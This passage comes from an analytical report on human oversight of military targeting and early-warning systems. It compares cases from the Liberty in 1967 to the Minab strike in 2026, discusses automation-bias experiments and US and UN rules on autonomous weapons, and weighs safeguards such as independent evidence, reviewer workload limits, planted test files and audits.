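Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a September Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more public information about civilian life near a target. Central Command has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

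The new check could save a lot of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of 1,000 listed targets are really civilian buildings, and that the software finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Analysts would have to examine about 59 flagged targets, which at two hours each would take 118 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. Only about one flag in seven would be right, so analysts would need patience to take each one seriously. The software would also miss one civilian building, leaving it among the 941 targets that reviewers would probably check less carefully than before.

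This counts as verification if the software compares the old listing with evidence from other sources, such as new satellite images, public maps and a school's own website, even though it runs inside the system that proposed the target. If it mainly looks for contradictions within the military's own files, it would probably not have flagged the school, because the database was consistent and the analyst's note was kept elsewhere. The reported changes include both kinds of check. The added public information is the most valuable part, but it may be hard to update during a war. Iran, for example, shut down its internet on the first day.

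Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a school, a person still has to change the entry, or the building will remain listed as a military target for anyone who uses the database without Maven. The analyst's discovery in 2019 did not lead to a change in the entry.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. He said armies rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. The changes to Maven partly address that complaint, but the Pentagon has weakened its ability to learn whether they work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut the staff who protected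 civilians, scrapped a records database, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of the remaining staff.

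## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases differ in how much time there was to catch an error. The Minab listing had been wrong for about a decade when the missile hit, while the Patriot crews of 2003 had at most a minute to question a symbol on their screens. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | What arrived | Decision window | Independent evidence | If nobody acted | Outcome |
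|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American naval messages, 1967–69 | Urgent orders and reports, often late | About seven hours for *Liberty* | A written order, which took over three hours to reach London | The ship stayed near the coast | 34 killed on *Liberty*, *Pueblo* captured, 31 killed on the EC-121 |
| NORAD, 1979–80 | Displays of up to 2,020 missiles, or more by some accounts | 30 minutes at most | Yes, direct feeds from satellites and radars | No launch | Officers dismissed the alarms |
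| Soviet alarm, 1983, and Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Five false launches, then one real rocket | About 30 minutes, then about 10 | Little in time | No launch | Officers dismissed both |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Reports of a descending F-14 | Under four minutes | Yes: altitude readings, a timetable, another ship | The airliner flew on | 290 killed |
| Patriot, 2003 | False missile tracks | A minute at most | Very little | Tornado: probably no shot. F/A-18: by one account, the battery fired by itself | Three airmen killed |
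| Uruzgan, 2010 | Drone video and radio intercepts | Nearly four hours | Little, since everyone watched one camera | The vehicles drove away | Up to 23 killed |
| Gaza, since 2023 | Reportedly up to 37,000 names | Often weeks to check a name, sometimes minutes to strike | Yes, raw intelligence, which some officers reportedly skipped | No strike | No published count of mistaken strikes |
| Minab, 2026 | One old listing among 1,000 targets | At least weeks | Yes: newer images, the internet, an analyst's note | No strike | More than 150 killed |

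### Too many reports, too little time, or no real check

One way to test the overload explanation is to ask whether anyone had time for the check that would have exposed each error. Only the Patriot crews clearly lacked the time. On *Vincennes*, reading the airliner's altitude twice would have taken seconds. Staff at Kandahar needed only a map to see that the vehicles were nowhere near Khod. The Sixth Fleet could have called *Liberty* by voice radio, and Reuters found the Minab school in an online list of businesses.

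The test is a little unfair because it uses hindsight to choose the check. Captain Rogers was in a gun battle with dozens of things he could have checked, and nobody had told him that altitude was the one that mattered. An analyst with 1,000 files has the same problem on a larger scale. Still, the result suggests that lack of time was seldom the whole explanation.

Message traffic exceeded the American network's capacity in June 1967, but queues caused only a small part of the delay in the order to *Liberty*. The Israeli military has come closest to officially admitting overload, in connection with its estimates of civilian casualties. At Minab, overloaded analysts are a plausible cause, but no investigation has confirmed this.

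At NORAD, at Serpukhov-15, in the Persian Gulf and in Iraq, people each time had little time to respond to a single false report. NORAD's staff were not especially busy, and the panel at Serpukhov-15 showed only five missiles.

In other cases the check was mostly a formality. In the Minab case, reviewers kept checking a listing against itself. In Gaza, if the officers' accounts are right, a 20-second look at a name could confirm very little. Admiral Less's approval in 1988 was similar, since he knew only what the crew of *Vincennes* told him.

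The Uruzgan strike is the weakest evidence for the overload explanation, because the Predator crew had hours to assess what they were seeing and nearly all their errors favoured an attack. The EC-121 shootdown is nearly as weak as evidence, because no report to Washington could have saved the plane's crew.

### Why officers caught the nuclear alarms

The usual answer is that they had independent sensors. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist known for his pessimism about dangerous technology, used missile warning as an example of separate systems giving operators plenty of information, according to a summary of his book quoted in *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004). This explains 1979 and 1980 well. It explains 1983 less well, because Soviet radars would not have detected even a real attack for the first 15 minutes. In 1995 the radar had correctly detected a rocket launch.

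Independent evidence was available on *Vincennes* and at Minab, as it was at NORAD, but it did not prevent the deaths in those two cases. NORAD officers compared sources routinely, and had done so for 147 possible threats in 18 months. On *Vincennes*, the man who was supposed to check the reports was also talking to headquarters by radio.

Staged decisions are a second possible explanation. An American alarm had to pass through three levels of conference, and the early steps, such as starting bomber engines, were easy to reverse. Soviet leaders had to connect the launch system before anyone could use it. But the Israeli and American target lists also went through several stages, at least officially. Another stage helps only if the people there have different evidence and can stop the action. The lawyer at Kandahar had reached the right conclusion but had no quick way to get it to Khod. The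 Patriot standby rule, meant as an extra safeguard, may have caused the second shootdown, because readying a launcher in automatic mode amounted to firing it.

That leaves the cost of waiting. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm from failing to act on a true one. If the alarm has probability *p* of being true, acting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and waiting has one of *pM*. Acting is better only when *p* is greater than

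$$p^* = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

The table uses invented figures for deaths.

| Decision | Deaths if the alarm is false and people act | Deaths if it is true and they wait | Probability needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire a Patriot at a missile track | 0.1 on average, as friendly aircraft are seldom close | 10 | 1% |
| Launch nuclear missiles before any explosion | 100 million | 1 million extra | 99% |
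| Strike a listed building today instead of next week | 150 | 1 | 99% |

A Patriot crew could reasonably fire on weak evidence, and so, perhaps, could a captain who feared losing his ship. Officers handling a nuclear alarm could demand near certainty, because enough weapons would survive an attack to make waiting bearable. Both superpowers had spent heavily on submarines and other forces so that they would not have to launch in a hurry, although *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) cites estimates that the United States could launch about 90 per cent of its Minuteman missiles within three minutes of an order. Satellites also helped by giving 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, compared with about 15 from the early radars.

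The nuclear alarms therefore differ from *Vincennes* and Patriot in how dangerous it was to wait. That difference does not explain Minab, where weighing the risks also justified requiring near certainty, but nobody required it. A likely reason is that different people would be harmed by a mistake. A mistaken nuclear launch would probably have brought retaliation on the officers' own country. At Minab and Uruzgan the dead were strangers, while a commander who let a real enemy escape would have had to answer for it. Officers at NORAD also began by disbelieving the alarms, since no missile attack had ever happened, whereas the air controller at Khod had called the vehicles "bad" before the drone crew saw them.

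### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He classified technologies by their interactive complexity and coupling, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects the others, with no slack between them. In a system with both properties, small failures combine faster than people can make sense of them. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the design of the system, even if it happens rarely.

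By contrast, a failure in the middle of an assembly line has few unexpected effects elsewhere. Perrow adds in *Accidents, Normal* that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible.

The political scientist Todd La Porte and his colleagues asked instead why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents, and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts were struck that the Navy "performs very well with a young and largely inexperienced crew", although half of a ship's officers are replaced each year. In high-reliability theory, such results come from agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a culture in which junior people can act, learning from mistakes, and redundancy (more than one safeguard against the same failure).

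In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 near Thule, Greenland (*Book Reviews The Limits of Safety*). The first three columns below condense part of his comparison, as reproduced in *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014). The last column applies the comparison to this report's cases.

| Subject | High reliability | Normal accidents | Evidence from the cases |
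|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other aims | NORAD asked for a separate test computer and was refused for lack of funds |
| Redundancy | It makes a reliable system from unreliable parts | It adds complexity and encourages risk-taking | At NORAD it did both good and harm |
| Training | Constant exercises keep people reliable | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined | The *Vincennes* crew had trained hard, but not at telling airliners from attackers |
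| Learning | Organisations learn by trial and error | Blame and faulty reporting prevent it | NORAD fixed the fault of November 1979, and a different one appeared in 1980 |

Sagan sided mostly with Perrow. But *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes his view that the American military had done better than "we should have reasonably expected", though worse than people knew. He blamed the limits of organisations in general, not incompetence. Borrie gives another example of competing aims. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

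Perrow's theory explains well how the NORAD alarms began. In June 1980 the false attack warning came from messages NORAD sent to test its lines, so a safety measure produced the danger. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of metal added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. High-reliability theory better explains how the alarms ended, with trained officers comparing several sources. The second Patriot shootdown also fits Perrow's theory, if radars interfering with each other created the false track and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. *Machine Failing* adds a cause that both theories leave out, which is how the software was bought and developed.

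Neither theory explains Uruzgan and Minab as well. Both cases had plenty of slack, so Perrow would expect people to catch a small error. But the American target records were too loosely connected, because the analyst's correction sat in a tool with no link to the main database. High-reliability theory describes what was missing, such as learning from mistakes, more than it predicts the failures.

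Dulac and colleagues criticise both schools. They note that the high-reliability researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather. In war, safety has to compete with speed and the mission, and Dulac and colleagues cite *Vincennes* as a sign that combat makes crews less reliable. One definition calls an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not, which they say would cover almost any organisation still operating. They think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also simplify a system or build slack into it.

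They also distinguish reliability from safety, which matters for targeting. People can do their jobs reliably and still make the whole system less safe if those jobs serve some other goal. A staff that delivers 1,000 targets on time every day is reliable in this sense, whether or not the target files are accurate.

### When redundancy helps

Sagan gave three reasons why adding safeguards can backfire. A single error can defeat all the safeguards at once (common-mode error), each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel better protected may take bigger risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested these reasons in *How a System Backfires* by simulating a site that hires more and more security guards, and the simulation supported two of the three.

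The military cases include many common-mode errors, such as those involving a single camera at Uruzgan, a single database at Minab, and two radars of the same type in Iraq. Something like shirking delayed the order to *Liberty* in 1967, when duty officers in Germany did nothing for three hours because they thought London was acting. Overcompensation is harder to find. The closest example is the Army's decision after 1991 to give its highly automated Patriot batteries less experienced crews, but the Army may have had other reasons.

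A simple formula from reliability engineering shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose each check misses an error with probability *q*, and that a share *β* of those misses would defeat every check. The chance that *n* checks all miss the error is then

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^n$$

With *q* at 10 per cent and *β* at one half, a single check misses 10 per cent of errors, two checks miss 5.25 per cent and three miss 5.01 per cent, so the third check catches almost no additional errors. If the checks were independent, three would miss only 0.1 per cent.

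This is a reason to choose safeguards carefully, but not to have fewer. Bunn likewise argues in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's reasoning shows that managers of nuclear plants must think about the number of guards, but does not show that extra guards bring no benefit. NORAD's direct sensor feeds clearly helped, because they reached the other command posts by a separate route and somebody there was looking at them.

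### Luck or good safeguards?

*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), lists 13 incidents from 1962 to 2002 that it describes as near uses of nuclear weapons, including two of the NORAD alarms, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket. It concludes that "the world has, indeed, been lucky". It argues that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol, and that nobody can count on the next person to do the same.

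The French strategist Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. On this reading, the false alarms are evidence that the safeguards work. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of nuclear alarmism, pointing out that eight more countries have built the bomb since 1945 and none has used it, despite many crises. Every close call shows both that something failed and that something else caught the failure, a difficulty that Sagan, quoted by Ford, calls "the catch 22 of close calls".

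It helps to compare the cases by how many barriers remained between an error and an attack. In the 18 months that the senators studied, 147 possible threats led to four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference, so about one alarm in 37 passed the first barrier. If the threat assessment conference were equally good at stopping them, a false alarm would have reached a missile attack conference, which included the president, about once in 14 years. If the president's decision were an equally good barrier, a false alarm would have led to a launch about once in 500 years.

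Those figures are extrapolations from a few events, but they support Tertrais's account of 1979 and 1980. The emphasis on disobedience doesn't fit these alarms either, because NORAD's officers mostly followed their procedures and judging the warning was part of Petrov's job.

The case for luck is stronger when we consider what might have happened in a worse year. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but a severe crisis would weaken all of them. If fear caused each of the last two barriers to let through one alarm in three, the interval would fall from 500 years to less than four. Officers had no control over whether relations with Moscow were calm when a chip failed. Chatham House (2022) has since put more weight on the growing complexity of nuclear policy, which is closer to Perrow's explanation than to individual heroism. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues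 that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, especially now that the last senior witness of the Cuban missile crisis has died.

The period without nuclear use since the 1945 bombings is too short to settle whether states can manage the weapons safely. If the chance of nuclear use were 3.6 per cent a year, or about one in 27, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without it, so a risk that high cannot be confidently ruled out. Governments have wanted far lower risks. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1955 US Army study that set the acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States at one in 100,000 a year. Demonstrating a rate that low from a clean record alone would take about 300,000 years. Sagan, as Borrie quotes him, therefore wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who say that states can manage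 the weapons safely forever.

### What the record leaves out

Governments decide which nuclear alarms the public hears about. The alarm of 28 May 1980 was unknown outside the government until the National Security Archive published Harold Brown's memo in 2012. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis also remained almost unknown for years. Lewis and colleagues say their 13 incidents may be all that occurred or only those that became public. They found little on China or North Korea, and they warn that Britain and the United States can look more accident-prone simply because they release more information. Airlines learn from open investigations of their accidents, but Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that the American government has published little about its nuclear risk assessments.

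The count also depends on which kinds of event the researcher includes. Lewis and colleagues leave out weapons accidents, whereas Bennett's *Historical Case Study* lists 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonations alone.

Survivorship bias also distorts the record. The known false alarms all ended harmlessly, but if one had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The record is still some evidence of safety, because many historians would have survived a limited nuclear war, but it is weakest as evidence that the worst outcomes are unlikely.

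Tactical errors, unlike nuclear false alarms, tend to become public when nobody catches them in time. A warship that shoots down an airliner faces a formal investigation, but if the captain decides not to fire, the only record is usually a line in a log. Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire in 2003 is publicly known largely because another battery had killed a pilot. So the contrast between nuclear alarms that officers caught and tactical errors that they missed comes partly from how the cases were chosen.

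The numbers from the Persian Gulf show how large this effect could be. American warships challenged 150 aircraft in the month before *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, so roughly one challenge in 151 ended in disaster. If NORAD had been equally likely to make a fatal mistake with each of its 147 possible threats, the chance of making none would have been

$$\left(\frac{150}{151}\right)^{147} \approx 0.38$$

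Radio challenges are much more routine than missile warnings, and a month picked because it ended in a shootdown overstates the danger. Even so, NORAD's clean record over those 18 months would not be surprising if its officers had been no more reliable than the warships' crews. The argument that they were safer therefore has to rest on their sensors and procedures rather than on that record.

Even this rough comparison is impossible for the recent wars. No figure is available for how often reviewers rejected targets in Gaza, and reports on the Iran campaign give the number of targets struck but not the number rejected.

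## Rules and methods for keeping human authority meaningful

Figures from real wars on how often people reject a machine's advice are not available, so the best figures on how people treat such advice come from experiments. These cannot reproduce a war, but they show how often people accept wrong advice.

### What experiments show

In some of the early work on Tomahawk cruise missiles, people planning simulated strikes used the software more often when they were short of time, but did not clearly change how they solved the problem. The engineers Cummings and Guerlain analysed which tasks the Navy should automate in its controls for a new version of the missile, and considered it equally important to find those it should not. Their design study did not measure how often operators accept bad advice.

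In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias by testing 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds and with some features hidden, and decided whether each was friendly or an enemy. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then suggested an answer, right or wrong at random, and the person could switch.

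In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer after about 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about the technology switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little background know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. People switched more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two points.

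Switching is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was often right. The participants had got only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, so it was sensible for many of them to take advice from a supposedly tested system.

In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the AI's answer.

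| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it counts only trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets were less than half as likely to be misled, and they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested.

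The last row is probably misleading in suggesting that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. With 236 cadets each completing five easier rounds, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with advice. The paper analyses 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Since it counts advice as followed only if the person switched, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

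Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did. Neither study used a real AI system. The researchers chose an answer in advance and labeled it as the algorithm's.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any army would accept from its software. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate. A reviewer whose software is right 99 times in 100 gets little practice doubting it. These experiments may therefore understate the danger of accurate software, and they didn't test tired officers with a queue of files.

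*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for people who use automated systems.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It was first issued in 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and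 follow the law of war. The directive also calls for training and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Leaving the word open is reasonable, since a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile doesn't have the hours that an analyst can spend on a building. But nobody has to state in advance what level is appropriate for which kind of target, so a commander could approve a list after looking at each name for 20 seconds and say afterwards that this was enough.

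The directive is about weapons, so it may not cover the software that compiled the lists in recent wars. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds that people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and recommends only tightening the existing definitions.

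In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update by 3 September, with a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

International commitments are looser. The United States launched the Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Its provisions, which are not legally binding, include training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover the warnings on which a president would base that decision. False warnings were the source of danger in the nuclear alarms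 of 1979 to 1983, even though a person would always have made the final choice.

Large majorities at the United Nations want to go further. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for more talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Neither vote set a standard for how a commander must decide.

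The separate talks on a binding agreement have moved slowly because they require consensus. A May 2025 draft included a requirement for states to take measures against automation bias. By October 2026, wording on human control had dropped out of the UN draft, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("AI weapons as the bar for 'human control' drops: a disaster?") in the Korean magazine 한겨레21. In November, the states failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted this failure.

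The most detailed text so far is an American draft law, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 version of the annual defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about what it was doing, and stop it or take manual control. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central record of failures and near misses. The draft also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets.

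Senator Mark Kelly, who added a provision to a defense bill, wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Authority differs from responsibility, because an officer can be responsible for a strike that she had no real opportunity to question.

The table shows what each text gives the person who has to decide.

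| Rule | Status | Minimum time | Information | Staff or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Pentagon policy | None | An understandable interface | Training |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | None | An understanding of the system's limits | Training, including on automation bias |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Not binding | None | None | None |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Presidential order | None | The ability to monitor and correct a system | A training curriculum |
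| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Not law when approved in June | None | Monitoring data | Supervision by operators |

All but the statement on nuclear weapons call for more than a human decision. But none of the five sets a minimum time or a minimum number of reviewers, so an overloaded staff could comply with any of them. Units may have to fill the gap themselves. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

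### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put speed first. It set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not imposed by law, and it told the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but object that the department has not built up the staff and testing needed to use the new models well. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies approved to supply such models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models.

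NSPM-11 followed on 5 June and replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. NSPM-11 tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensure that no company can switch off or alter an AI system on which the military depends. It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses its assurances about civil liberties as lip service.

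The memorandum provides no money for making AI dependable, as Kane and Chaudhry complain. They also complain that it does not say which office is responsible for that work and that it demands new models within a month. But the published text gives three senior officials 120 days to propose methods of testing and managing risk, and the one-month deadline comes from the January strategy.

Part of the case for speed is that rivals, according to the memorandum, are adopting military AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also states that AI can protect civilians by making operations more precise. There is some evidence of efficiency too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That makes Palantir's similar claim more believable,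 though a comparison of output does not show how many targets were wrong.

On 16 September, critics of the pace of military AI told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried deployment can defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped how it fails. Something similar happened to the Patriot crew that stopped believing its screens in 2003.

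The two sides are partly arguing about different steps. Suppose a staff has 1,000 working hours a day, and each target takes nine hours to prepare and one to check. The staff can handle 100 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to one hour, the commander can choose to have the staff handle 500 targets with the same one-hour check, or the same 100 with nine hours of checking each.

Recent decisions lean towards more targets and more autonomy. The Senate committee paired its safeguards with a call to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to verify that these systems work, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo, dated 2 December, came two months after Defense Secretary Hegseth proposed the command.

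### Independent evidence and longer decision windows

Checking against independent evidence has the best record of any method. It ended the NORAD alarms within minutes. At Uruzgan, several teams had no such evidence and repeated what they had seen through one camera. Similarly, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias make people question the machine's answer and verify it themselves, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation also comes from the system that made the recommendation, so even a clear one doesn't independently verify it.

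A second source costs money to build and takes time to consult, and requiring two sources to agree means missing some real threats. These drawbacks are acceptable when the target is a building, because the strike can wait. They may be too great for a ship or a battery under missile attack, where the second source must already be on the same screen as the first, as the airliner's altitude should have been on *Vincennes*.

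More time to decide helps only when people use it to get new evidence. The Predator crew had nearly four hours and spent them looking for weapons. The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of time alone, because the harder rounds had both shorter viewing times and better-hidden features, and either could have made people rely on the advice.

Allowing more time to decide is much harder in some cases than in others. For nuclear forces, it means paying for submarines and command posts that can survive an attack. A warship may have to stay further from an airport and so give up some of its mission. For a fixed building, it usually means striking a few days later. But a militant or a mobile launcher may be gone by then, and a planner who loses such a target will press for a shorter wait next time.

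### Limits on targets and the authority to refuse

A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would address overload directly. If *c* reviewers each work *h* hours a day and a proper check takes *t* hours, they can approve at most

$$N = \frac{ch}{t}$$

targets a day. The table shows how many people a two-hour check would need on eight-hour shifts. The last row uses a figure that Kane and Chaudhry take from a book on Project Maven.

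| Pace | Targets a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days in Iran | 342 | about 86 |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 250 |
| Maven's reported peak pace | 5,000 | 1,250 |

At the average pace, the review workload is modest for a military the size of America's. The opening day is harder, but most of its targets are fixed, so reviewers can start on them weeks earlier.

The evidence for such a limit is mainly arithmetic. Neither aircraft experiment varied the number of cases per person, and no army is known to have published a trial of such a limit. Reviewers could also meet a limit by leaving files open for two hours without reading them. A limit makes no sense for missile defence, because the attacker sets the number of targets.

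The authority to refuse an attack is easy to grant but hard to make effective. Alpha Battery's officers in Iraq held their fire despite an order to launch, and probably saved a pilot. The lawyer at Kandahar and the intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target were both right, but neither could stop the strike. They needed a direct line to the person about to fire and a rule suspending the attack until someone answered their objection.

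Reviewers who can refuse an attack will sometimes refuse one on a real threat, and commanders may resent their refusals. When the Air Force took away Patriot crews' freedom to fire in 2003, Hawley thought it had in effect removed the system from the war. A fair arrangement would let a reviewer halt a planned strike on a building but not the launch of an interceptor already needed against a missile. It would also have to protect the careers of reviewers who refuse.

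### Rehearsal with false data

Reviewers get little practice at questioning software that is usually right, but rehearsal can provide it. Suppose that one file in 100 contains a serious error and a reviewer handles 20 files a day. She will see a real error about once a week. If her supervisors add one deliberately false file a day, she will have an error to find every day, and her workload will rise by 5 per cent.

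Planted errors also show how well a team catches mistakes. If it catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate is probably between about 70 and 90 per cent, which is far more informative than the share of targets it rejects.

The evidence that such training works is encouraging but indirect. The cadets did better than the public, perhaps partly because of their training, and team training improved performance in the Navy's experiments after *Vincennes*. But Patriot crews with revised software and training still shot down simulated friendly aircraft in 2006. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files rather than real mistakes, unless the people who write the files keep changing the type of error.

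The main danger of testing reviewers with planted false targets is that a reviewer may miss one and it may reach a weapon. NORAD's alarm of November 1979 began in a similar way, when simulated missiles appeared on live screens. Each planted file therefore needs a hidden marker, and a system that does not depend on the reviewer's attention must use that marker to block the file before the order to strike.

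### Review after the fact

Review comes too late for the people already harmed, but it is the only one of these methods that can show whether the others work. It led to repairs at NORAD and in the Patriot force, but it also fails easily. None of the data recorders in one Patriot battalion was working in 2003, and the Minab report stayed unpublished while officers went on choosing targets.

The Senate draft's record of near misses would help, because a near miss reveals a fault before anyone dies. Independent auditors can also look for faults before a disaster by checking a random sample of approved files. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one file in 100 is wrong. At two hours per file, the audit would take 600 hours, or a week's work for 15 people. Checking all 13,000 targets struck in Iran at that rate would take 26,000 hours.

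The auditors would have to rely on fresh evidence rather than the database used to compile the file, and report to someone outside the command that approved the strikes. Commanders have reason to dislike both conditions, because the files contain secrets and the findings could end careers. Keeping the audit classified but sending its error rate to Congress would partly address these concerns. Outsiders could then see whether the rate was rising without learning any target's name.
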